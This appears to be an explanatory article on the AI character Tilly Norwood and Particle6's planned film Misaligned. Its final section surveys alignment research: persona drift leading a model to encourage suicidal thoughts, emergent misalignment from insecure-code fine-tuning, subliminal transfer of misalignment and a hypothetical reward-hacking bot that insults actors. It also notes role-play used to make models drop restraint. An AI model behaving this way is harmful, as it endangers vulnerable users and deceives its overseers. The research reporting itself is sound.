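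Four hours after the upload, the video had just over 4,000 views and about 80 comments, most of them hostile, according to Gizmodo's *AI-Generated Actor Tilly Norwood Drops a Music Video Ahead of the Oscars*. C21Media's *New Particle6 video starring much-maligned AI actress Tilly Norwood slated by viewers* reported "hoots of derision" on YouTube. Four hours is too short to judge an audience, and "AI Commissioner" eventually reached about 600,000 views, according to de Jong (2026) in *Tilly Norwood*, a magazine interview with van der Velden. But press attention far exceeded public interest that day, as Gizmodo said it did whenever Particle6 released something with the character.

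Critics objected to both the video's workmanship and its message. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Tilly Norwood Drops Dreadful Music Video* (2026) pointed out garbled text in the picture, which people had already noticed in images on the character's website. Popverse's *AI "actress" Tilly Norwood releases music video shaming actors for hating AI* (2026) called it "the most tone-deaf music video in the history of marketing stunts". The timing supports that complaint, since a song calling on actors to "take the lead" came out the same week they were bargaining over how to protect their jobs from characters like this one.

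### How performance capture drives a generated character

Filmmakers used performance capture long before generative AI. For *Avatar*, which van der Velden mentioned to de Jong as a comparison, actors wore suits with markers and had small cameras in front of their faces. Software applied their movements to a digital skeleton, which moved a three-dimensional model that artists had built.

Ordinary cameras film Van der Velden as she acts, and she wears no sensors. Particle6 hasn't named the software it uses to process the footage, but tools of this kind usually work in two steps. One program estimates, frame by frame, where the actor's joints are, which way her head faces, where she is looking, and what shape her mouth and eyebrows make. A video generator then uses those measurements and an approved picture of the character to produce new frames in which the character makes the same movements.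 Nobody has to build a three-dimensional model. The generator starts from visual noise, as it does with a written prompt, but the recording narrows what it can produce.

Particle6 described the technique as "only available this year", but Runway, one of the suppliers for "AI Commissioner", had released a tool in October 2024 that transfers a filmed facial performance to a generated character. The studio may have meant that the results had only just become good enough to use.

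When a prompt describes a woman who hesitates before she lies, the model uses patterns in its training data to fill in how long she hesitates, whether she looks away, and whether she smiles before or after she speaks. An actor makes these choices while performing. A director can also ask an actor to repeat a take and look up a second later, whereas running a prompt again usually changes much more than that. Two actors performing a scene together on camera could time their replies to each other, which the separately prompted characters in "AI Commissioner" could not.

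The character's performance can differ from van der Velden's recording. Their faces have different proportions, so the generator has to adapt her half-smile and may flatten or exaggerate it. People can also alter the result later. Brodesser-Akner raises this as a general objection to AI in acting, because a producer could change an actor's performance in postproduction without permission. Van der Velden runs the company and has little to fear from that, but an actor she hired to play the character might want a contract that forbids it.

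She told de Jong that starting from a real performance works very well for "maximum emotion or nuance", but asked whether a human actor would always be better than what software could soon create. In the press release for "Take the Lead", by contrast, she said that "people remain at the heart of it".

### Who is acting

Van der Velden performed the acting for "Take the Lead", and the vocals were generated with Suno. The day after the release, Particle6 posted a clip on Instagram showing the character in the top half and van der Velden in the bottom half, both punching the air on the word "fake". TheWrap's *AI-Generated Tilly Norwood Makes Debut in Music Video About Her Backlash* described the video as made "entirely using AI tools", a description that omits van der Velden's performance.

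Film musicals have often divided a part in this way. Audrey Hepburn is still regarded as having acted the lead in *My Fair Lady*, even though Marni Nixon did most of the singing. That case differs from this one because Nixon was a person and was paid for her work.

Capture answers SAG-AFTRA's objection about life experience but not the one about training data, since the generator that draws the face was trained on other people's footage with or without capture. The effect on jobs is harder to predict. A captured role still needs an actor, but the actor doesn't have to look the part and could play several roles in one film. Van der Velden, who is 40, plays a woman in her twenties. Actors who lose parts because of their age or looks could benefit considerably, though some of the parts they gain would otherwise have gone to young actresses.

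Brodesser-Akner thinks it also explains the whole project. Van der Velden spent three years in Los Angeles and came to believe that she wasn't pretty, young or thin enough to succeed there. In Brodesser-Akner's view, she built the character to have the career she had missed. Van der Velden strenuously objects to this theory and says she loves the work she does now. But she played Brodesser-Akner a second, unreleased song, made from another essay, and paused it after the words "because I'm still acting" to say, "This is referring to me."

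### One face, several systems

The New York Times profile gives the clearest account of what people see when they look at Tilly Norwood. Brodesser-Akner describes three modes that share little besides a name and a face.

| Mode | Source of the movement and expression | Source of the words and voice | Known example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | A video model following a prompt | A script or prompt, with a generated voice | "AI Commissioner" |
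| Digital twin | A person on camera, often van der Velden | Depends on the production | "Take the Lead", with singing by Suno |
| Interactive | Tavus, in real time | ChatGPT for words, ElevenLabs for voice | The London interviews |

"Digital twin" is a confusing name for the capture mode, because the character doesn't look like van der Velden. In union terms, the character isn't a digital replica of her.

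The systems behind the character did not work together smoothly in the interviews. When Brodesser-Akner asked a question, the character's head swelled for a moment, and a long pause followed before the answer. The software was evidently receiving pictures from the laptop's camera, because the character commented on people's smiles, but it greeted "you two" when three people were in the frame. By the next day the head kept its shape and the pauses were shorter. Mark Whelan, the executive who adjusted the ChatGPT prompts overnight, had asked ChatGPT how to make the character seem more natural. A new prompt could well shorten the replies and therefore the pauses, but it doesn't as easily explain why the head stopped swelling, so something else may have changed too.

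As IBM points out, the version of the character that talks to fans runs on different systems from the one in films, so its remarks about itself are poor evidence of how Particle6 makes its films. It told Brodesser-Akner that its training included "all that lovely stolen furniture from culture". ChatGPT generated that line to suit a cheeky personality, without any special information about what Google or Runway used to train their video models, so the line doesn't confirm the unions' main charge, although it sounds like a confession. The character's views on the acting teacher Sanford Meisner are also poor evidence, because the software that generates them doesn't produce its film performances.

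Tilly Norwood's face can easily be moved from one system to another. For the magazine's own illustrations, its staff prompted ChatGPT for pictures of a young woman in particular poses, then sent them to Particle6, which adjusted them until she looked like Norwood.

Van der Velden told de Jong that building the character's "brain" felt like raising a child, though the process described in the profile seems closer to editing a script between performances. Advanced Television's *Xicoia hires Prime Video's Whelan* (2026) announced Whelan's appointment on 2 March, and Broadcast called it the company's first major appointment. He had spent six years working on social media strategy at Prime Video, which is useful experience for building a character's following but not for making drama.

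### The test scenes

Particle6 also spent months making scripted scenes with the character. The Drop's *Particle 6 begins development on AI feature film Misaligned* (2026) describes these scenes as internal test productions. Brodesser-Akner gives the only detailed account of such work. A director whose films have made at least $250 million at the box office had read about the character and asked to experiment with it. The director agreed to speak only anonymously, partly for fear of becoming a pariah in Hollywood but more, it seemed, because they didn't know whether the work would be good.

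The project was a pilot for a workplace drama in which the characters can see what they imagine. The director flew to London and directed several scenes. Particle6 created two more AI actors and hired a director of photography, a costume designer and a composer. Van der Velden played Tilly Norwood through performance capture. It is unclear whether anyone acted the other two parts, but Brodesser-Akner calls those characters "generative", which suggests that software generated their performances.

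The studio hasn't published the software it used, the number of shooting days, the length of the scenes or their cost. In the July announcement that Televisual printed, it referred only to "months of experimentation" and said the scenes were meant to answer three questions:

- Could AI support "premium narrative filmmaking"?
- Could current tools produce emotionally engaging scripted drama?
- Could Tilly Norwood "genuinely carry a story as a lead"?

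Outsiders can't check the answers to these questions. Answering the one about premium filmmaking would require production records, such as how many shots the team discarded and how many hours each usable minute took. Testing emotional engagement would require viewers who don't work for the studio, and Particle6 hasn't reported showing the scenes to any. Several scenes from a pilot also can't show whether a character can carry a story, because a lead has to hold an audience's interest throughout.

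Van der Velden answered the first question with a qualified yes, but she played the lead and runs the company that wanted to make the film, so she was not a neutral judge. The director offered an outside opinion, that she was a good actor who responded well to notes. This is encouraging about her ability, but it is weaker evidence of how much of her acting survives once the software has replaced her face.

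### What the public can see

In March, Particle6 promised the character's "official AI acting debut later this year". Its spokeswoman, Michelle Waldron, said people would see the character acting "in the not too distant future", according to Netflix Junkie's *AI Actor Tilly Norwood Is Back With a Music Video*. The debut may be "Audition Tape", which the official Tilly Norwood website listed in September as a 2026 film, separately from projects still in development. The listing doesn't give a running time or name the crew or software, so "Audition Tape" could be one of the test scenes, a separate short or a promotional clip.

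Even less is known about *Architectrix*, the planned short film. The file name of its promotional picture on the website contains "gpt-image-2-edit" and "gigapixel", which suggests that someone edited the picture with an OpenAI image model and then enlarged it with a Topaz program. A number in the file name looks like a timestamp for 1 June 2026. If so, the studio was preparing publicity for the short about a month before it announced *Misaligned*.

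"Take the Lead" and the split-screen clip are the best public evidence of what performance capture adds. They show that the character can follow van der Velden's gestures through a comic song, which is much easier than a quiet argument between two people. Brodesser-Akner called the character's acting "wobbly". She felt some emptiness and a little dread, and found van der Velden's old *Miss Holland* episodes far more compelling. But she never saw the director's scenes, so she couldn't judge the studio's most serious attempt at drama.

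Many readers thought the magazine shouldn't have run the profile at all. In *Low Profile*, Landymore quotes one who accused Brodesser-Akner of "giving oxygen" to a "cruel and demeaning fever dream". By the time Brodesser-Akner reached London, Van der Velden had already hired comedy writers to develop a "dramatic comedy" about the character living through the world's hatred. This was probably an early version of *Misaligned*.

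## The July 2026 announcement and how the film is to be made

Particle6 announced *Misaligned* in a press release on Monday 6 July 2026. The studio introduced the film and its lead, then turned to the crew, which it called "the bigger story", according to Prensario's *Particle 6 Develops AI-Assisted Film Misaligned and Opens Crew Recruitment* (2026). The studio also outlined the plot and promised to train film professionals in AI on the job.

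The studio named no director, writer, financier, distributor or human cast member. It published no budget and didn't list the software it would use. It also gave no release timeline, as The Washington Times (2026) noted two days later.

Some of these gaps are normal. Companies often announce a film early to attract money and people, and they would be unwise to promise a date before they have either. But the announcement usually names someone whose past work suggests what the film will be like, and Particle6 offered a lead that had never appeared in a feature. The missing writer probably matters least, since van der Velden had already hired comedy writers for what may have been the same project. The missing distributor matters more, because without one the finished film may never reach cinemas, although Particle6 could put it online itself.

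When Particle6 announced *Misaligned*, it was still recruiting key collaborators, whom it described as "currently being attached" in the longer text that Televisual printed. In the film business, people are "attached" to a project once they have agreed to take part if it goes ahead, often before they sign a full contract. ABC News reported that, according to the release, the film "has key collaborators attached", which wrongly implied that recruitment was complete. Some people may already have agreed, since Neira (2026), in *AI actress Tilly Norwood has been cast in first feature film lead*, wrote that the studio was attaching "additional" collaborators. On 23 July, Resident (2026) wrote that announcements about them were still to come.

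### The hybrid crew

Particle6 calls *Misaligned* a hybrid production and uses the term in two ways. In the release, it means that directors, writers and editors from traditional film and television will work with AI specialists. In the company's FAQ, it refers to technique and distinguishes such productions from fully AI-generated ones. TVBEurope's *Particle6 plans first full-length artificial intelligence feature film* described the plan as "a mix of AI and traditional filmmaking", which may lead readers to expect sets and cameras. The release says that traditional filmmakers will take part but not how much they will film. Cameras might record only the person whose movements drive the character.

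According to the FAQ, Particle6 uses AI to explore ideas in development and to design characters, voices, props and settings before production. Afterwards, its own team edits, adjusts the colour, designs the sound and raises the resolution. Among a traditional crew, an editor's job would probably change least. A costume designer could still choose a coat, but might deliver a picture for the generator to copy instead of having the coat made. A cinematographer could choose the lighting and lens without using physical lights or lenses.

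The studio says it has retrained its own staff of more than 30, and it runs entry-level placements that put newcomers straight into AI production. The Drop reported that it plans to recruit crew for *Misaligned* from the wider industry and to train and mentor them during the production. This could suit freelancers who can't afford to stop work for a course, provided the studio pays them normal rates. Particle6 hasn't published the pay, the number of places or the length of the training. Prensario's headline about opening recruitment was premature, or at least no vacancies came with it.

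The offer is also a warning, since Van der Velden told Webb that people in the creative industries will "only have a job if you know how to use AI". If she is right, experienced crew need the training more than Particle6 needs any one of them, which would weaken their negotiating position.

According to the release, directors, writers and editors will join the AI specialists. It doesn't list actors, although the studio's own retrained staff includes some. Van der Velden, quoted by Neira, expects actors to join "the AI genre" through digital twins. Any human cast in *Misaligned* could therefore include licensed replicas of actors who never perform a scene for it.

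Particle6 has also become more open about the technology. In April 2025, van der Velden told Drop Media that in scripted work "the audience should never know AI was involved". She reasoned that viewers would accept AI only if the result felt human. The studio now promises to disclose AI's role in its work, and would have little reason to make *Misaligned* without AI.

### What a feature requires beyond short clips

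The character's known work is a two-minute sketch, a four-minute music video and various short clips. A 90-minute film with shots averaging five seconds would have 1,080 of them. If the character appeared in every shot and looked right in a hypothetical 95 percent, 54 shots would be wrong, an average of one every 100 seconds. The team could regenerate those shots, but someone would have to notice each error, and each new version would have to match the shots on either side.

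On an ordinary set, much of this consistency is automatic because the actress and her coat are the same each day. A script supervisor records details such as which hand held the glass. A video generator makes each shot afresh, so a button, a scar or the position of a chair may change if nobody specifies it. In 2025, van der Velden told Broadcast International that consistency had been a problem "even just a few months ago, especially with environments".

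A consistent voice is hard to maintain because people recognise one another by pace and habit as well as tone. A copied voice can keep the same tone throughout and still seem to belong to someone else if the character hesitates in one scene and speaks quickly in the next. A coming-of-age story makes this harder because the heroine's manner is supposed to change, and viewers have to be able to tell that change from a software fault.

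Directors also need repeatable performances because they often film a scene from several angles and cut between them. The actress's movements, such as lifting her head, must happen at the same moment in each shot. Two prompts are unlikely to produce identical timing. Performance capture may help, because in principle one recording of van der Velden could drive both the close-up and the wide shot. The studio would still have to check that the software rendered her movements the same way in both.

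IBM expects the film to mix fully generated scenes with scenes in which a person's movements drive the character. It inferred this from reports about the earlier sketch and from the New York Times profile, and acknowledged that Particle6 hasn't disclosed its tools for *Misaligned*. The guess is reasonable because the studio already uses both methods.

IBM also thinks the production will need a reliable record of which model generated each shot. Such a record would be useful because suppliers often replace their models. If Particle6 redid one shot ten months into the work, a newer model might draw the same face with slightly different skin or movement. The team could keep using the old model while the supplier still offered it, or risk a visible mismatch between shots. A record of which scenes contained recorded acting would also support the studio's claims to copyright in the United States.

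Particle6 has some experience with longer work. Galaxus described a history series by the studio in which Corjan Mol appears inside AI-generated scenes and then reflects on how the events shaped the present-day Netherlands. This is probably easier than drama, because a documentary reconstruction doesn't need to keep a character's face and motives consistent over a long story.

### What it might cost

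Particle6's claims about savings have varied. In April 2025, Drop Media reported that the studio was cutting costs by 60 percent across production. By October the studio claimed savings of "up to 90%" with no loss of quality, according to Resident's *Particle6* (2025). In March 2026 van der Velden gave Priestley a lower figure, "about half the time, half the cost". The table applies these claims to a hypothetical film that would normally cost £5 million.

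| Date | Claim | Cost of the imaginary film |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 60 percent lower | £2 million |
| October 2025 | Up to 90 percent lower | £500,000 at best |
| March 2026 | About half | About £2.5 million |
| July 2026 | AI needs "substantial amounts of human craft, skill, judgement and time" | No figure |

The claims don't strictly contradict one another, because "up to" describes the best case and the studio sells many kinds of work. A 90% saving is believable for van der Velden's own example, a shot of an animal in the snow that would otherwise require flying a crew to Lapland. It is much harder to believe for a comedy-drama, because AI can remove the flights and sets but the production must still pay for months of writing, performing and revising. For *Misaligned*, half the usual cost is therefore a better starting point than a tenth, though that figure is only the studio's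 estimate.

The Romanian director Radu Jude had a similar experience with *Dracula* (2025). In Film Comment's interview *Vulgar Spirits*, he said he had to make the film with half its intended budget and used AI images for scenes he couldn't afford. He hated such images at first, but then found that they took "a lot of human creativity", as the composer working with him moved them from one program to another. Jude wasn't selling AI services, so he is a more independent witness than van der Velden.

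Budgets for other AI features vary so widely that the use of AI is a poor guide to a film's cost. *Love You*, a 95-minute AI-generated film released in 2025 in the Indian language Kannada, reportedly cost one million rupees, or about $12,000. *Critterz*, an animated feature made with OpenAI's support, had a planned budget of just under $30 million. A low budget wouldn't prove that AI had saved money. *Flow*, which won the 2025 Oscar for best animated feature, cost about €3.5 million and used free conventional animation software. To show a saving, Particle6 would have to publish what it spent and a credible estimate of what the same script would have cost with a live cast.

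### Whose jobs

Particle6 responds to the charge that it destroys jobs by arguing that cheaper production makes more projects possible. Van der Velden has forecast that AI will triple production, according to Screen Daily's *Tilly Norwood creator on "fascinating" backlash*.

Whether that would help workers depends on the size of the saving. If each production cost half as much and the number of productions tripled, total spending would rise by 50 percent. If each cost a tenth as much, the same tripling would leave total spending 70 percent lower, and production would have to grow tenfold to keep spending level. If the share spent on people stayed the same, the studio's forecast would help workers only at its lower estimate of savings.

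Even if total spending stayed the same, the money would go to different people. Describing AI's environmental benefits to Priestley, van der Velden said it lets a production skip "the flights, the catering, the generators on set". These provide work for people such as drivers, cooks and electricians. The new jobs are different, such as the "head of character" she mentioned to Webb. A costume designer might retrain for AI production, but a caterer would have much less to gain from doing so.

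Among Particle6's own productions, the music video gives the best indication of how many actors the film might employ. Of the 18 people credited, only van der Velden was an actor. *Misaligned* may need more, particularly if different people perform the other characters, but performance capture allows one person to play several parts, and van der Velden, who owns the company, is available for the lead. Actors learn their craft through small parts, which are among the jobs Hume expected AI to threaten, and the studio's entry-level placements don't obviously replace them.

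Film and television jobs were already scarce for reasons other than synthetic performers. Fuster (2026), in *Sean Astin Responds to SAG Actors' Outcry Over Health Insurance*, reported that thousands of SAG-AFTRA members were struggling to pay their dues and qualify for the union's health plan. Astin told them in October that "no agreement can make studios produce more or make audiences watch". His remark was about the amount of production, and the shortage of work does not prove that AI characters had taken it. But actors with little work have more to lose from each leading role that goes to software. A real tripling of production would address the problem Astin described, as long as the new productions hired actors.

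### The claim to be first

In the release, Particle6 called *Misaligned* "its first full-length AI feature film" and the character's first leading role in a major production. These are firsts for the company, but some reporters presented the film as a first for cinema. Stein wrote that the character would "make history", and Neira wrote that the company claimed it was the first feature with an AI actor in the lead. The versions of the release in Televisual and Prensario do not contain that claim, though Particle6 may have made it to Neira separately.

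If it did make the claim, it would be wrong on a plain reading, because *Love You* already had AI-generated leads. Older films had leads made with other computer techniques, such as Aki Ross, the heroine of *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within* (2001). Animators made Ross look like a real woman, and the actress Ming-Na Wen voiced her. The Japanese games company Square hoped to cast Ross in other films, much as Particle6 plans to do with Tilly Norwood. *Final Fantasy* lost so much money that Square closed the studio that made it.

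More recently, the American director James N. Kienitz Wilkins made *The Misconceived* with video game software. According to Film Comment's *IFFR 2026*, he had planned a live-action film, but several independent studios turned it down. Members of the cast and crew provided the characters' movements, and John Magary voiced the lead. The film is a precedent for van der Velden's argument that computer techniques can rescue projects with no money, and it also gave work to performers. Artists built its figures in three dimensions, so it isn't an earlier example of a lead made with generative AI.

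Filmmakers have also used generative AI for other parts of a feature. *About a Hero*, which opened the Amsterdam documentary festival IDFA in 2024, had a script generated by a model trained on the director Werner Herzog's interviews and writing. Its makers also used AI to synthesise a voice, according to *Documentary*. The film did not have a synthetic performer in the lead.

IBM makes the claim more carefully, saying that Tilly Norwood may be the first artificial character to get top billing in a feature. Aki Ross is an obvious problem for this claim if "artificial" includes older computer animation. *Misaligned* might still be the first feature built around a generative AI character that its makers had already promoted as an actress, but it has no release date, so another studio could release such a film first.

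### Val Kilmer in *As Deep as the Grave*

*As Deep as the Grave* uses AI to recreate Val Kilmer, who died in April 2025. The performance debuted in 2026 at CinemaCon, an annual convention for cinema owners, and IBM mentioned it alongside the news about *Misaligned*. The two cases have little in common beyond the technology, because the AI Kilmer is a digital replica and Tilly Norwood is not supposed to copy anybody.

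With a replica, it is clear whose permission a producer should seek. Under a California law in force since January 2025, a producer generally needs consent from whoever controls a dead performer's rights before using a replica in a film. The performer may also have left evidence of their wishes. In 2021, after throat cancer had damaged his voice, Kilmer worked with the company Sonantic on an AI copy of it. This shows that he was open to the technology, but not that he consented to a particular role. Van der Velden told Webb that she would ideally want consent from the person before death as well as from the estate. She was discussing a cancelled plan to put James Dean in a film about the Vietnam War, which nobody could have asked him about before he died.

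Nobody equivalent to Kilmer's heirs can refuse on Tilly Norwood's behalf, because Particle6 owns the character. If the unions are right about the training data, thousands of performers contributed to the character, but none of them has as clear a claim to it as Kilmer's heirs have to his face. Any fee for Tilly Norwood would go to the studio, whereas the fee for a replica of a real actor can go to the actor's family.

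The replica is also harder to get right in one respect, because viewers who know Kilmer's decades of films can see when a smile or a pause is wrong. Tilly Norwood has no original to compare it with, so Particle6 can change the character's smile before filming starts, as long as it then stays consistent throughout the 90-minute film.

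## The plot of Misaligned and what alignment means

Particle6 has published only a short synopsis of *Misaligned*. The film is set in the Tillyverse, which the studio describes as a surreal digital world in the Cloud. Its heroine, Tilly, is an AI who has never had a real body, a childhood or experiences of her own, "only access to everyone else's". A "seductive rogue bot from the dark web" persuades her to abandon her guardrails, and she begins to develop desires, impulses and ambitions. She becomes more human and more famous, and begins to feel ashamed "that her very being has been built on the whole of humanity". ABC News quoted a version of the synopsis in which she becomes "terrifyingly human", but Televisual's version omits "terrifyingly".

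According to Lottie Webb, a producer at Particle6, the bot lures Tilly into a quest to explore herself, which leaves her doubting that she has an identity at all (Northeastern University, *Love it or loathe it, the movie ‘Misaligned’ is provoking debate*, 2026). The studio hasn't revealed how the film ends, what the bot wants, or who built Tilly in the story.

IBM called the title "a rather on-the-nose reference to AI alignment". Most of the synopsis has some counterpart in research on how AI systems come to depart from their developers' intentions. But in the plot, losing restraint, gaining bad desires and becoming human are one process, while in real systems they are separate.

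### Everyone else's experience

The heroine's lack of a childhood is the most accurate part of the synopsis. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make a chatbot in two stages. They first train a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. A model that can continue a nurse's diary and a con man's letter has in effect learned to play both the nurse and the con man. Developers then teach it to play one character, a helpful and harmless assistant.

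"Access" is slightly misleading as a description of the first stage's result, since the model can't normally look up a particular person's memory of a summer holiday. The plot also fits the chatbot version of Tilly Norwood better than the on-screen version, because conversation can't change a video generator's outlook.

### How developers train guardrails in

The second stage supplies many of a chatbot's guardrails. Developers train the model to imitate carefully chosen conversations. They also collect people's ratings of its answers, train another model to predict those ratings, and adjust the chatbot until it scores well. Some also train it to follow a written statement of how it should behave. Separate filters may check the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

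The heroine abandons her guardrails by choice. A chatbot can't choose to remove a separate filter, and it can't detach its trained restraint, because the same internal numbers produce its refusals and all its other responses. But a user can sometimes persuade a model to drop that restraint, often by asking it to play a character who has none.

Lu and colleagues studied how reliably models stay in the assistant character. They had three openly available models play 275 characters, from editors to ghosts, and answer 240 questions in each role under five different instructions. They recorded the models' activations (the numbers passing through the network as it writes) and looked for the main scale along which the characters differed. In all three models, characters similar to the ordinary assistant, such as consultants and reviewers, were at one end of the scale, and bards, ghosts and sea monsters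 were towards the other. In Alibaba's Qwen model, "actor" was among the five characters farthest from the assistant.

The researchers then followed the models through long conversations. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near the assistant end, but they drifted away when a user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. In one test, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far with a simulated user in distress that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within a normal range reduced such replies without making the model less capable. The researchers concluded that training "only loosely tethers" a model to its assistant character.

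The film's bot has therefore chosen a plausible method, since a quest for self-knowledge resembles the kind of conversation that causes drift. Drift is normally temporary because a new conversation starts with the assistant again, but the heroine's transformation lasts for the rest of the film.

### When narrow training changes everything

A lasting change usually takes more training, and it can affect much more of the model's behavior than the trainer intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and gets code with a security hole, without any warning or comment. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also began giving disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as asserting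 that AI should enslave humans and suggesting a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. The researchers call this "emergent misalignment".

They ran several comparisons to find out what caused it.

| Further training given to GPT-4o | Effect on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| None | No misaligned answers |
| Insecure code, supplied without comment | 20% of answers misaligned |
| Secure code | No similar effect |
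| The same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class | No similar effect |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests | No similar effect |

The fourth row is the most informative because the code is the same and only the apparent intention differs. The researchers think the model learns what sort of assistant would behave this way. An assistant that quietly hands over dangerous code is malicious, and a malicious assistant also gives malicious answers on other subjects.

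The last row contradicts the plot of *Misaligned*, in which Tilly drops her guardrails and then develops new desires. Models trained to comply with harmful requests lost a guardrail but didn't become broadly malicious. The models trained on insecure code did become broadly malicious, yet they still typically refused openly harmful requests, so a developer who tested only for refusals could have missed the problem.

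The 20 percent figure comes from eight questions the researchers had selected, but Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate was 6 percent on a broader set of 48. The effect also varies between models, from nearly absent in weaker ones to about 50 percent in the newer GPT-4.1.

Nadaf tested whether the malicious character already exists in a model before bad training begins. He gave Qwen2.5-14B identical passages, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and measured how the activations differed. The difference was similar across four unrelated subjects. When he blocked this pattern throughout bad training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to an untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent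 of the time.

This is good evidence that, in this model at least, bad training brings out a character the model could already play. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same scale of characters in a version of Google's Gemma that had never been trained as an assistant, which suggests that models get their range of characters from human writing. If so, the film's bot doesn't need to bring anything from the dark web, because a heroine with access to everyone's experience already has access to that of liars and bullies.

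Nadaf's method doesn't solve the problem, because the blocked model also failed to learn the narrow task it was trained on. His version of the insecure-code comparison also didn't reproduce the original pattern. Models trained on the code with an educational explanation gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 percent for those trained on it without one. Nadaf did find the expected contrast at the first step of training, before any answers had changed, but that is a much less direct measure.

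Emergent misalignment seems real, but other researchers have also urged caution about it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training examples. Earlier work had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the damage, but most of that apparent recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for the length of the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models and thirteen sets of training examples, and found that two models with almost the same rate of bad answers can misbehave in quite different ways, so the rate alone is a poor guide to how a given model will behave.

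### Could a rogue bot do it?

One model can pass bad behaviour to another through training data. Betley and colleagues told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the numbers alone. The trained model gave misaligned answers, mostly when a question was laid out like the training examples. Training on numbers from a model without the instruction had almost no such effect. However, the numbers from the model told to be evil often included some with negative associations, such as 666 and 911.

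A stranger version of this, called subliminal learning, doesn't seem to depend on such clues. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a model told to be obsessed with cats writes ordinary-looking numbers, and a second model trained on them may start answering questions with "Purrfect!" The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, an inexpensive fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. It studied openly available models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation may not apply to the OpenAI models in which others had reliably found the effect.

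In both cases a person has to collect one model's output and train the other on it. The film's bot instead exerts its influence through seductive conversation, which is easier to show on screen than a spreadsheet.

### Misaligned without becoming human

The plot departs furthest from the technical idea when Tilly's misalignment makes her human. Northeastern University compared the story to *Pinocchio*, but Tilly becomes human by giving up her restraint, whereas Pinocchio becomes a real boy by learning to behave. The plot treats human desire as the malfunction, which is a good comic premise but a poor guide to real systems, because a misaligned model need not resemble a person more than an aligned one does. On the scale that Lu and colleagues found, human roles such as consultant and tutor sit at the assistant end. When the researchers pushed models hard in the other direction, the models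 often began to write in a mystical, theatrical style.

A system can also be misaligned without having anything like ambition. Betley and colleagues describe two older concerns in the field. In reward hacking, a model exploits a loophole in how its trainers score it. In goal misgeneralization, it learns a goal that worked well in training but differs from what people wanted. They regard emergent misalignment as a different kind of failure, in which a model shows varied harmful behaviour with no particular goal behind it.

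Suppose a studio set up an AI system to run Tilly Norwood's Instagram account and rewarded it for every comment. The system might learn that insulting actors draws the most comments, and so post insults. It would be misaligned, because the studio wanted admirers but rewarded comments. The system would not need to want fame, know what fame is, or feel anything about the actors. This could happen without a rogue bot, because the fault would lie in what the studio chose to reward.

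Fame is an odd symptom of misalignment for Tilly. Van der Velden wanted the real character to be famous from the start. If Tilly's makers in the film want the same, she would be doing what they intended by becoming famous. By the usual definition, she would be aligned with them on that point, whatever the public thought of her.

### The union's charge as a plot

The synopsis also reads like an answer to SAG-AFTRA. In September 2025, the union said that the character "has no life experience to draw from, no emotion", a statement that The New York Sun's *AI ‘Actor’ Tilly Norwood to Lead First Feature Film* quoted after the film was announced. Tilly starts the film with "no lived experience of her own". She then acquires emotions, including shame about how she was made, which is the subject of the union's main complaint. The parallel is probably deliberate, since van der Velden said in the announcement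 that "art will most definitely be imitating life".

But the synopsis broadens the complaint in a way that helps the studio. SAG-AFTRA was speaking for professional performers, a large group, but one that has a union and that someone could in principle pay. Tilly is ashamed of being built on "the whole of humanity", which has no similar body to claim payment. Van der Velden's earlier phrase, "trained on all of us", was just as broad.

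Tilly is also the wrong one to feel shame, because she didn't choose her training data. In the real dispute, technology companies decided what to train on and Particle6 decided to use their products. The synopsis doesn't mention anyone like them, though the script may.

### Self-criticism, satire or publicity

Van der Velden, who in March had called the character "a bit of fun", promised a film that would be "funny, chaotic and self-aware", with "something deeper about identity, performance, and our very human fears around AI" underneath. The word "fears" implies a worry that may prove groundless and calls for reassurance, whereas the unions think they have a grievance and want consent and payment.

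Several critics took the announcement mainly as publicity. Engadget's *AI golem Tilly Norwood is reportedly 'starring' in a feature-length movie* (2026) called the character "more like a ragebait machine than a serious attempt" to bring AI to film, and doubted that the film would ever exist. In *Controversial AI ‘actress’ Tilly Norwood lands her first starring role* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), the critic Richard Crouse suspected that it was a bit of a stunt. Euronews' *Controversial AI 'actress' Tilly Norwood to make feature film debut* (2026) told readers to get ready to roll their eyes at the plot. Every film announcement is publicity, so the charge matters only if Particle6 does not seriously intend to make the film. The months of test scenes and the writers van der Velden hired suggest that the company does intend to make it.

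Others found the story unoriginal. Jason Donati, an animator at Northeastern University, called it a standard fish-out-of-water plot, though he thought it was new for an AI character to question its own existence. The idea is less new than it looks if people write the character's lines and van der Velden acts them through performance capture. The A.V. Club's *Tilly Norwood's first "movie" sounds uncannily familiar* describes the plot as strikingly similar to *Barbie* (2023), in which a doll leaves her artificial world and becomes human. It adds that a character more or less playing itself "doesn't inspire a ton of confidence about her range".

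*Barbie* is also relevant to the question of motive because it shows that a company can sincerely make fun of itself and profit from it. Mattel, which owns the doll, helped produce a film that mocks Mattel's executives and repeats feminist complaints about the doll, and the film was excellent advertising for both. Particle6 already does this on a small scale. It sells an Anti-Tilly hat and used the backlash as material for its song "Take the Lead". Van der Velden's earlier character Miss Holland also suggests that she enjoys satire.

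The film is therefore most likely a satire that also promotes Tilly. The case for reading it as self-criticism is weaker, but the studio did choose to include in its synopsis the accusation that it profits from stolen work. Viewers who come to like Tilly might take her shame more seriously than a union's press statement.

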